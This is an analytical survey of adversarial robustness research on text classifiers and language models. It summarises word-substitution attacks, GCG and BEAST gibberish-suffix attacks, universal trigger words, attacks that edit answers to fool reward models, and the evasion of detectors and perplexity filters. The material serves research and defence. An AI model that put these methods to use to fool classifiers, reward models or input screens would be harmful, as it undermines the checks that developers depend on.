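By contrast, A2T succeeds less often against RoBERTa on all four datasets, and particle swarm does so on three. Across the whole table, RoBERTa is more vulnerable in 14 comparisons and less vulnerable in 10. A researcher who ran only A2T would conclude that RoBERTa's pretraining helps against attacks as well as on new domains, but running only PWWS on sentiment would lead to the opposite conclusion.

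Yoo and Qi suggest that the A2T-MLM attack tends to change a text's correct label. A good classifier then changes its answer and is counted as fooled, while a weaker one may keep the old label and appear robust. RoBERTa would then do worse under A2T-MLM because it is the better model.

The idea could extend to PWWS and BAE, since crowd workers rejected most of the replacements from both. It also fits RoBERTa's better results under A2T, which has stricter limits. But the SNLI results don't fit it well. Substitutions change the correct label most easily in natural language inference, so RoBERTa's disadvantage should be largest there, but the two models are within 1.5 points of each other on SNLI under every attack except A2T. For TextFooler, PWWS and particle swarm, this may be because success rates above 90% leave little room for a difference, but that explanation doesn't apply to BAE or A2T-MLM.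 To settle the question, people would have to label the altered texts that fooled each model.

### More models, and a stricter count of successful attacks

BERT and RoBERTa are only two models, and both are old. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, and used several others in single experiments. They took their datasets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and formed 101 pairs of a training set and a test set from a different source.

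Some of the usual tests of cross-domain accuracy had become too easy. In 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. In most of these pairings, even a small model did this. Models fine-tuned on MNLI, for example, also did well on SNLI, though they had trouble with DNLI, another set of inference pairs. Almost all the pairings for paraphrase detection and for checking claims against evidence remained difficult, and no reading comprehension model both scored above 90 and lost little on new data.

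On test sets that people had deliberately made difficult, the results again depended on the task. The best sentiment classifier reached 95.7% on IMDb reviews that experts had edited slightly to change the correct label. In natural language inference, the best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%, although the models that achieved them scored over 90% in-domain.

Gupta and colleagues also used CheckList, a method that tests a classifier's basic skills one at a time. Some tests are simple examples with an obvious answer. Others make a change to a text that should alter the answer, or one that should not, such as adding a typing error. The researchers used 53 tests for the task of deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. All the models scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but their overall CheckList accuracy was as low as 51%. On seven of the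 tests, no model scored above 60%.

Larger models generally did better on CheckList, but the improvement levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, did no better than T5 with 11 billion.

For the adversarial test, Gupta and colleagues ran five attacks (TextFooler, BAE, PWWS, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which alters characters) against the 19 models on 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News. They object to the usual success rate on two grounds. It counts texts whose correct label has changed, and it assumes that nobody screens the input. In their version, the numerator contains only attacks that meet all of these conditions:

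- The classifier labelled the original correctly and gets the altered text wrong.
- The altered text still has its original label, in the judgement of GPT-4.
- A detector, a BERT model that they trained to tell real texts from ones altered by TextFooler, lets it through.

The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of real examples on MNLI and 0.8% on AG News. TextFooler's success rate on MNLI against GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters) dropped from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's success rate fell by an average of 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 on AG News, even though the detector was not trained on any DeepWordBug examples. The researchers conclude that defenders can easily stop current attacks and that these attacks are not a deep test of robustness.

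Part of that decline is a genuine correction. GPT-4 judged that TextFooler had changed the correct label of about 40% of the MNLI examples. The researchers estimate that GPT-4 was wrong 10% to 20% of the time, but its figure is not far from the human result for BERT-Attack, where judges gave 30% of altered MNLI pairs a label other than the original.

But changed labels can't explain a drop to 6%. An attack that fools the classifier on 95% of the texts and changes the label on 40% must still fool it on at least 55% without changing the label. Most of the remaining decline comes from the detector, which the attacks didn't try to evade. TextFooler already discards candidates that fail its similarity filters, and an attacker who knew about the detector could also discard those it flags. The detector is a fine-tuned BERT, so it is likely to have BERT's weaknesses. The experiment supports the claim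 about attacks that ignore the defence, but the 6% is not an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Error rates and parameter counts up to ChatGPT

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, plotted adversarial and natural performance against the number of parameters for ten models, which ranged from about 400 million to 176 billion parameters. They gave the generative models instructions but no examples. The two smallest models, DeBERTa and BART, had been fine-tuned for natural language inference. The adversarial texts came from the public development set of AdvGLUE and from round 3 of ANLI. The texts from new domains were product reviews from Flipkart and 100 medical cases from DDXPlus, for which the model had to pick one of 50 answers.

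The paper's adversarial measure, which it calls an attack success rate, is an ordinary error rate, since each published figure corresponds to a whole number of wrong answers out of the complete test set (14 of 78 for ChatGPT on Quora questions, for instance). The AdvGLUE column below averages the five tasks. The other domains have F1 scores, for which higher is better.

| Model | Listed parameters | AdvGLUE errors | ANLI errors | Flipkart F1 | DDXPlus F1 |
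|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 53.3 | 66.7 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| BART-L | 407M | 57.3 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 5.3 |
| DeBERTa-L | 435M | 55.6 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 57.6 | 66.5 | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-L | 11B | 51.0 | 68.6 | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | 54.1 | 70.0 | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| OPT | 66B | 54.5 | 58.3 | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175B | 42.0 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
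| text-davinci-003 | 175B | 43.5 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 175B | 29.9 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 20.2 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 57.6 | 66.5 | 28.0 | 0.1 |

Up to 66 billion parameters, size makes little difference on AdvGLUE, and most models are near or below chance. The four largest models have almost the same listed size, but their error rates range from 29.9% to 57.6%. OpenAI had trained three of them to follow instructions, so the difference in training probably matters more here than the number of parameters. The listed sizes are also doubtful. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's technical details, and the 11 billion parameters listed for the "large" Flan-T5 is the size of the largest version, whereas a "large" T5 has about 0.7 billion.

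GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores in seven of the eight tests, despite a thirtyfold difference in size. Flan-T5 has the same score as them on three of the AdvGLUE tasks. The most likely reason is that each model gave the same answer to every example in a test. If so, the models could not do these tasks from instructions, so their error rates don't measure robustness.

ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every adversarial task, but some margins were tiny. On the sentiment task, it misclassified 59 sentences and Flan-T5 misclassified 60. Wang and colleagues had to use small samples because ChatGPT had no programming interface at the time.

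DeBERTa does as well as ChatGPT on Flipkart product reviews but makes almost twice as many errors on AdvGLUE. ChatGPT, the newer model, therefore appears to be better on adversarial text but no better on another domain, which is the reverse of the result for BERT and RoBERTa. The AdvGLUE comparison may be unfair to DeBERTa, though, because the test consists largely of examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, and DeBERTa is much more closely related to those two than ChatGPT is. Flipkart also may not have been a new domain for ChatGPT. The dataset appeared after ChatGPT's training data ended, but Wang and colleagues point out that product reviews are common on the internet.

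### Size without a defence

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used the Pythia family, ten language models with up to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. They also used the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's output layer with a classification layer and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples per task.

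There were six classification tasks:

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| IMDb | Whether a review is positive | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5 | 99.5 |
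| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6 | 96.0 |

The last two columns give the lowest accuracy on unaltered text over repeated training runs. The smallest classifier has only 7.6 million parameters.

The attacks add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of the original text. In the baseline attack the tokens are random. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens that push it towards the wrong answer, which requires access to its parameters. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and needs only the model's outputs. A reader would notice the gibberish more easily than a word substitution, but these attacks avoid the main problem with substitution, which is that it can change the correct label. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the label can't change because the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second word or password. For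 the other tasks, the researchers checked the labels of a random sample by hand.

Without any defence, larger models were sometimes harder to attack. On IMDb, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and on WordLength, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, greater size seemed to help on IMDb and Harmless but not on Spam, and had no clear effect on Helpful.

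The difference between small and large models was also smaller in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, partly because Qwen2.5 covers a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data also plays a role, because larger models generated much of it.

Larger versions of a model also did not consistently lose less accuracy under natural shifts. Model size can have a much larger effect under attack, but the effect is no more consistent. On Spam, this effect can't be predicted from accuracy on ordinary emails, because all the classifiers are almost perfect on them.

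### The attacker's effort

Howe and colleagues also varied how long each attack ran. Let $\rho$ be the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation that the attacker spends on one text. They fitted straight lines of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

While success is rare, this is approximately $\rho \approx 10^b\kappa^a$, so doubling the computation multiplies the success rate by $2^a$. The slope $a$ measures how much the attacker gains from extra computation. For all three attacks, the success rate rose smoothly with computation, and there was no level at which more computation stopped helping. Larger models usually had a smaller slope, but on Spam, BEAST had a larger slope against larger Pythia models than against small ones.

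Attacking a larger model would take more computation even if size did nothing for robustness, because every step of the search requires running the model. The researchers therefore divided the attacker's computation by the computation used to pretrain the model. For Pythia, both quantities grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the division amounts to counting the steps of the attack. Larger Pythia models took more steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

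### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they attacked the current model to obtain 200 examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack from round to round because a fixed attack soon stopped finding errors.

On several tasks, the success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text from the same domain usually stayed level or improved. The researchers did not test the models on other domains.

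Large models needed fewer rounds of training than small ones to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. The training also didn't help large models more than small ones. Large models that were harder to fool at the start kept their lead but didn't extend it.

Models of every size trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, the weaker attack. When the attacker placed the string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning, so the training had evidently not taught them to disregard gibberish wherever it appears.

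In one case, training against random strings helped small models more than large ones. It lowered the success rate of GCG from over 95% to under 75% on small models but helped large models little. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training taught small models something simple, that the input may end in odd text, and that large models had already learned this.

### Doubling both budgets

If the attacker and the defender both double their computation, the attacker gains ground at every model size that Howe and colleagues examined. They estimated how much computation GCG needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the relation is close to a straight line. If $A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ the defender's and $k$ the slope of the line, then

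$$A \propto D^{k}$$

All the slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.6, for example, a defender who doubles the training raises the effort an attack requires by a factor of only about 1.5, since $2^{0.6}\approx1.5$. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The lines for larger models lie higher, so an attacker needs more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues infer that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from models with at most 12 billion parameters and one kind of defence.

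The defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to repeat the work for every text. This favours the defender against someone trying to get millions of different spam messages through a filter. It matters less if the attacker needs only one success, with any text. At a success rate of 2%, that attacker can expect to need about 50 attempts.

The researchers found that screening inputs for improbable text was impractical as the only defence against gibberish. They measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a passage low probability, in 21 texts before and after a BEAST attack. The highest perplexity of any passage in the text rose in only two cases. Perplexity also varied so much among ordinary emails and conversations that any threshold would have blocked many harmless texts or missed many attacks.

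### Reward models, and time to reason

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked more recent models with a much larger budget. One was a reward model they built from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. Choosing the better of two answers by score is the same kind of decision as in the Helpful task. The researchers picked 100 prompts for which every version of the model they compared had scored a good answer above three bad ones, then edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one.

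The search could take up to 512 steps and examine 256 candidates at each step, or about 131,000 altered texts, whereas TextFooler needed roughly 1,100 queries per IMDb review against BERT. With the larger budget, the ordinarily trained reward model failed in 93.3% of cases under simple edits such as swapped letters or repeated words, 95.3% under replacements chosen with the model's gradients, and 99.3% under replacements proposed by another language model. The replacements proposed by a language model took about 49 steps on average. That many replacements can change the meaning of an answer considerably, but word swaps made only to raise a score are unlikely to have made a bad answer better than the good one.

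Tamber and colleagues also attacked two kinds of search model, one built from BERT and the other from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. Edits to irrelevant passages succeeded in nearly all cases against these models too. The three models do different jobs, so their results can't be used to compare sizes, but they show that using a newer and larger pretrained model doesn't protect against a long search for adversarial edits. The researchers warn that the same models can look misleadingly robust under a smaller search budget.

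A large budget makes the success rate a less sensitive measure, so they also counted the steps. A combination of four kinds of adversarial training reduced the success rate of simple edits against the reward model from 93.3% to 62.7%. For replacements proposed by a language model, the success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, but the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83. These averages count each failed attack as 512 steps.

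Current language models can also spend more computation per answer by reasoning first. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this reliably improves robustness. Howe and colleagues' own classifiers assign labels without reasoning, so their results on model size don't show whether reasoning helps.

In an earlier, less encouraging study, Gupta and colleagues gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 groups of nearly identical texts with different correct answers, and counted a group as solved only if every answer was right. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering did not raise this score on any dataset. Sampling several explanations and taking the most common answer raised it on two datasets. Nobody had searched for Flan-T5's own errors, so this was not a fresh attack. The model is also far weaker than the reasoning systems of 2026.

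## How adversarial texts differ from texts of another domain

RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on new domains but often easier to fool with word substitutions, which is odd if both kinds of failure come from the same weakness. One hypothesis is that both occur because classifiers rely on shallow cues, patterns that predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it. A classifier would then fail when a new domain removes the cues or an attacker manipulates them. Another hypothesis is that adversarial texts and texts from another domain are different kinds of input, and that classifiers fail on them for different reasons.

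### Cues that crowd workers leave behind

The best-documented cues are in natural language inference. The crowd workers who produced SNLI and MNLI read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

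The researchers call the patterns behind this result annotation artifacts. To find them, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is high when a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together more often than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The top words for contradiction include "nobody" and "no", since negating the premise is a quick way to contradict it. "Cat" also ranks high, probably because many of the captions describe dogs. Entailments contain general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral hypotheses often add a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody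 is" in its data was a contradiction.

More capable models also did better where these cues were enough. The best of three neural models scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. That model must use more than the cues, because 72.7% is far above chance. Some of the cues are also legitimate evidence, since a sentence about a dog is also about an animal.

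The survey by Li and colleagues puts dataset biases, domain shifts and adversarial attacks into one framework. It divides a text's features into general features $g$, which predict the label everywhere, and biased features $b$, which predict it only in the training distribution $P_0$. If the two are independent given the label $y$, then

$$P_0(x)=\sum_y P_0(g\mid y)\,P_0(b\mid y)\,P_0(y)$$

A change of domain can break the relation between $b$ and $y$. According to the survey, attacks that use a model's gradients tend to alter $b$ as well, because the gradients help locate the features the model relies on. These adversarial changes then count as "subtle domain shifts".

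This is more a definition than a finding. Any procedure that alters texts produces a new distribution of texts, so an attack would count as a distribution shift regardless of why it succeeded. A theorem that Gokhale and colleagues cite connects the two kinds of robustness, but only for data close to the training distribution. The survey itself warns that attacks can produce texts that rarely occur in practice, or change the correct label, which its framework assumes stays fixed.

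### Attacks built from the cues

If artifacts cause adversarial failures, an attack should find the artifact words, and those words should work as an attack without any search. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tested both predictions in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for a "trigger", a word or short phrase that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong label when added to any text. The search starts with a filler such as "the", computes how the model's loss for the wrong label on a batch of texts changes with the filler's embedding, and swaps in the word that should lower that loss most. It repeats this on further batches.

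For SNLI, the researchers used two models with GloVe embeddings, one of them ESIM, to search for adversarial words, and put a single word in front of each hypothesis. They also tested the words on a third model that the search had not used, with ELMo embeddings, which depend on context.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM, before and after | ELMo model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5 / 0.03 | 90.9 / 0.5 |
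| Neutral | nobody | 84.6 / 0.5 | 83.0 / 13.6 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3 / 73.3 | 85.2 / 60.7 |

"Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word, and the other triggers also ranked high for the labels they produced. Adding "nobody" to a hypothesis arguably changes its meaning, so this example is weak evidence on its own. But the researchers also took high-PMI words from the training data, and adding one of them, "tv", lowered one model's accuracy on entailments to 1.45%. "Tv" doesn't negate anything, so the model must have learned from the dataset that it signals contradiction.

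Contradictions were much harder to disguise as entailments. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the main cue for entailment is the number of words the premise and hypothesis share, which a fixed trigger can't increase.

Artifacts explained less of the triggers' success in question answering. Some triggers for "why" questions contained "because", which often precedes the answer in the training data, but other effective trigger words had low PMI or never occurred near an answer. The best of twenty triggers assembled from high-PMI words worked only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) similarly found that words associated with fair clauses could disguise unfair ones from a classifier of contract terms, but less successfully than triggers found with the model's gradients.

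These experiments show that an attacker *can* use dataset artifacts. However, Wallace and colleagues tested models older than BERT, and they inserted the same word into every text, which differs from searching for synonyms in a particular text.

### Synonyms are usually rarer words

Word-substitution attacks leave a distinctive pattern in word frequencies. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often the replaced words and their replacements occurred in the training data. They compared two attacks with two simpler procedures, one that replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms and one that picked the most damaging synonym for each word. The table gives the results for RoBERTa on IMDb, where accuracy on the full, unaltered test set was 93.4%. The frequencies are average natural logarithms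 of the word counts.

| Procedure | Replaced words | Replacements | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3 |
| Most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7 |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0 |

The gap of 2.5 for PWWS means the replacements were roughly 12 times rarer. Part of the gap comes from words that never occurred in the training data, but a gap remains even when those words are excluded.

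The damage depends on which synonyms are chosen, not just on how rare they are. Random synonyms were just as rare as the most damaging ones but did far less harm. Any substitution tends to introduce rare words, because most synonyms of a common word are less common.

Mozes and colleagues used the pattern to build a detector. It replaces each rare word with a more frequent word of similar meaning and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops sharply. In one review, the PWWS attack had changed "smart" and "sweet" to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and the detector restored both words. On IMDb, it caught 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks while flagging 9.3% of ordinary reviews, and its replacements raised accuracy on the attacked reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%. This improvement doesn't show that rarity caused the errors, since undoing the substitutions would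 help whatever the cause. When the researchers limited the attacks to replacements as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much weaker, but they also had fewer words to choose from.

Rare words could still link adversarial failures to cross-domain failures. Because a classifier sees few labelled examples of a rare word, it may learn an accidental association between the word and a label. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) hypothesizes that such associations cause some adversarial examples, but cites evidence that they don't cause all of them.

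### Two synonyms in a linear classifier

A small invented example shows how one flaw can be harmless in a new domain and disastrous under attack. A bag-of-words classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Its weights are as follows, and every other word counts as 0:

| Word | Weight | Word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1.0 | bad | −1.0 |
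| funny | +1.2 | dull | −1.2 |
| fresh | +0.8 | stale | −0.8 |
| creditable | −0.4 | droll | −0.9 |

The weights of "creditable" and "droll" are wrong. Both words are rare, and the few training reviews that contained them happened to be negative.

Suppose 99% of reviews express their opinion with two words from the first three rows, both positive or both negative. Film reviews use "funny" and "dull", and restaurant reviews use "fresh" and "stale". "A good and funny film" scores $+2.2$, "good and fresh food" scores $+1.8$, and the negative versions score $-2.2$ and $-1.8$. The classifier is at least 99% accurate in both domains, although the word frequencies differ between them.

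An attacker now changes "a good and funny film" to "a creditable and droll film". The score becomes $-0.4-0.9=-1.3$, and the label flips. Either replacement alone would have failed, leaving scores of $+0.8$ and $+0.1$. If $S(x_i)$ contains the word $x_i$ and its permitted synonyms, and $w$ gives the weight of a word, an attacker who may replace every word can lower the score by

$$\sum_i\Big(w(x_i)-\min_{s\in S(x_i)}w(s)\Big)$$

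In the example, this is $1.4+2.1=3.5$. The attacker picks the word with the worst available weight at every position, while ordinary writers in a new domain have no reason to choose words that way.

The same two weights would also cause errors in a new domain if reviewers there often wrote "creditable and droll". Accuracy on new domains and accuracy on adversarial text can therefore share a flaw without rising and falling together, because the flaw's effect depends on how often each test set triggers it.

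### Inside BERT and RoBERTa

In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) compared how BERT and RoBERTa classifiers process adversarial text and text from another domain. The models were fine-tuned on IMDb, SST-2 or AG News. For each model, the other two datasets and Yelp provided the text from another domain. The adversarial texts came from TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues. The researchers usually drew 500 texts of each kind and never included an adversarial text together with its original.

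Word counts did not reliably separate ordinary texts, adversarial texts and texts from other datasets. Adversarial texts looked much like ordinary ones, as expected when most of their words are unchanged. Texts from other datasets usually stood out, but IMDb reviews were closer to the average AG News training item than AG News's own test items were.

The researchers then looked at the vectors inside the network. At each of the 12 layers, they took the vector $h$ of the special symbol at the start of the text. They fitted a normal distribution to the training texts of each class $c$, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes. A text's score at that layer measures how well it fits the nearest class:

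$$S(x)=\max_c\,-\tfrac12\Big[\log|\Sigma|+(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)\Big]$$

Texts from other datasets had unusually low scores from the first layer on. Adversarial texts were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones until about layer 10, and were usually easiest to recognise in the last layer. (An appendix describes the early layers as the harder place to recognise other datasets, but the results from layer 2 support the main text.)

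The classifiers gave their predicted label a probability close to 1 on ordinary texts and were much less certain about adversarial texts. They were sometimes confident about texts from other datasets and sometimes not.

Chiang and Lee combined these observations into a two-step test. If the score at layer 2 is too low, the text counts as coming from another dataset. If that score is high enough but the classifier's confidence is too low, the text counts as adversarial. Each threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary texts, which requires no examples of the other kinds. The table gives the results for BERT. AUROC is the chance that a random ordinary text scores higher than a random abnormal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the second column, adversarial texts count as ordinary. The last two columns leave out the stricter TextFooler, which produced only 40 texts on SST-2.

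| Training data | Other datasets, layer 2 (AUROC) | Adversarial, confidence (AUROC) | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97–0.98 | 78–91% |
| SST-2 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 | 62–81% |
| AG News | 0.86–0.93 | 0.89–0.97 | 53–82% |

Random guessing among the three kinds would be right 33% of the time. On IMDb, the stricter TextFooler was harder to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a three-way accuracy of 63% to 72%.

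Other differences between the texts complicate this comparison. News items have no correct sentiment label, so they are not a new domain for a sentiment classifier. Critics wrote the SST-2 texts and ordinary viewers wrote the IMDb ones, but SST-2's sentences are also much shorter than IMDb's reviews. The early layers may register only topic and length. A bigger problem is how the texts were selected. The classifier had misclassified every adversarial text and correctly classified every ordinary text from its own dataset, while the texts from other datasets were not selected by outcome. Low confidence and unusual vectors in the last layers could therefore be signs of any error, adversarial or not. Many attacks also stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just past the point where the classifier is undecided. An attacker who continued until the classifier was confident might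 pass the second step. Comparing adversarial texts with misclassified reviews from another domain would be more informative.

### What each explanation predicts

If attacks exploit cues in the training data, adversarial examples should fool other models trained on the same data. Jin and colleagues found that examples that had fooled an older model also fooled BERT much more often on SNLI than on IMDb. The shared-cause hypothesis therefore fits NLI, whose artifacts are well documented, better than sentiment classification. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024) offers another explanation for failures to transfer. In its experiments, adversarial examples worked best against models whose embeddings had the same number of dimensions as those of the model used to create the examples. A cue in the dataset would not explain this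 pattern, because it would be available to models of any dimension.

The two kinds of robustness don't always improve together, although a shared cause suggests that they usually should. They didn't in RoBERTa's results, and filtering artifact-laden examples out of SNLI improved average accuracy on other NLI tests but made the model less robust to altered text. In large language models, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* reports no clear correlation between the two for LLaMA2-7b, a negative one for LLaMA2-13b and a positive one for Mixtral. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but their results don't support a single dominant cause.

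If adversarial texts and texts from another domain are different kinds of input, a detector should be able to tell them apart, and Chiang and Lee's detector mostly could. But classifiers may still fail on both for the same reason. In the linear example, a detector could easily separate restaurant reviews from reviews containing "droll", even though the same faulty weight could cause errors in both.

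Observing a model's vectors can't show where a difference begins, because one that becomes visible at layer 10 may have started as a small change at layer 1. Similarly, a classifier may not use every attribute that correlates with a label in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026) separates the attributes it uses from the rest and tests that use causally. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) comes closer to a causal test of trigger words. After further training on examples in which these words appeared equally often with every label, the model resisted them better. Testing a model on a new domain and under a fresh substitution attack, before and after removing one such cue, would show whether that cue contributes to both failures.

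## Adversarial training on word embeddings and accuracy on other domains

Balancing a cue such as "nobody" across the labels works only for cues that are already known, but adversarial training doesn't require knowing the cues. For each training text, it looks for a small change that raises the model's loss, then trains the model to give the correct label anyway. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that in image classification this often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another. In text classification, accuracy has mostly gone up, including on other domains. However, the methods in these studies change word embeddings rather than words, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the models resist word substitutions.

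### One training step

A training algorithm can't change the word "good" slightly, but it can slightly change the vector for "good". Let $X$ hold the embeddings of all the word pieces in a text, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. Adversarial training adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings and looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

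The inner maximum is the worst loss within a radius $\epsilon$ of the text's word embeddings, and the outer minimum is the lowest average of this worst loss over all choices of parameters. The formula for adversarial accuracy is similar, but it uses the set of permitted texts instead of a ball of vectors.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a transformer, so researchers approximate it by projected gradient ascent. A training step on one text goes as follows:

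1. Start from a small random $\delta$.
2. Run the model on $X+\delta$ and compute $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ by a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, to $\delta+\alpha\,g/\|g\|$.
4. If $\delta$ is now outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update $\theta$ by ordinary gradient descent on the loss at $X+\delta$.

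A perturbation with two coordinates that starts at zero moves to $(0.3,0.4)$ when $g=(3,4)$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Its length is then 0.5, so if $\epsilon=0.4$, step 4 shrinks it to $(0.24,0.32)$. Each round requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a search with many rounds takes a lot of computation.

A linear classifier shows what this training does to a model. Suppose that it gives a text $x$ the score $w\cdot x$, and that $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The perturbation that hurts most points directly against the weights:

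$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|$$

The classifier therefore has to classify each text correctly by a margin of at least $\epsilon\|w\|$, which penalizes large weights. Ordinary regularization, which uses penalties to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely (overfitting), often has a similar effect. A transformer isn't linear, but adversarial training may also improve its accuracy by reducing overfitting, whether or not it makes attacks harder.

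### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

Every backward pass in the search can also produce the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the last of these gradients. FreeLB averages them over all $K$ rounds and updates the parameters once, so each text contributes $K$ perturbed versions to the update. Zhu and colleagues studied the effect on accuracy and explicitly set aside security. FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT Base from 78.3 to 79.4.

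Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty that ignores the correct label:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),f_\theta(X)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_s$ measures how far apart two sets of label probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies when a small perturbation changes the model's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. Researchers call this virtual adversarial training. SMART also penalises updates that move the model's predictions far from those of its recent versions, to preserve what it learned in pretraining.

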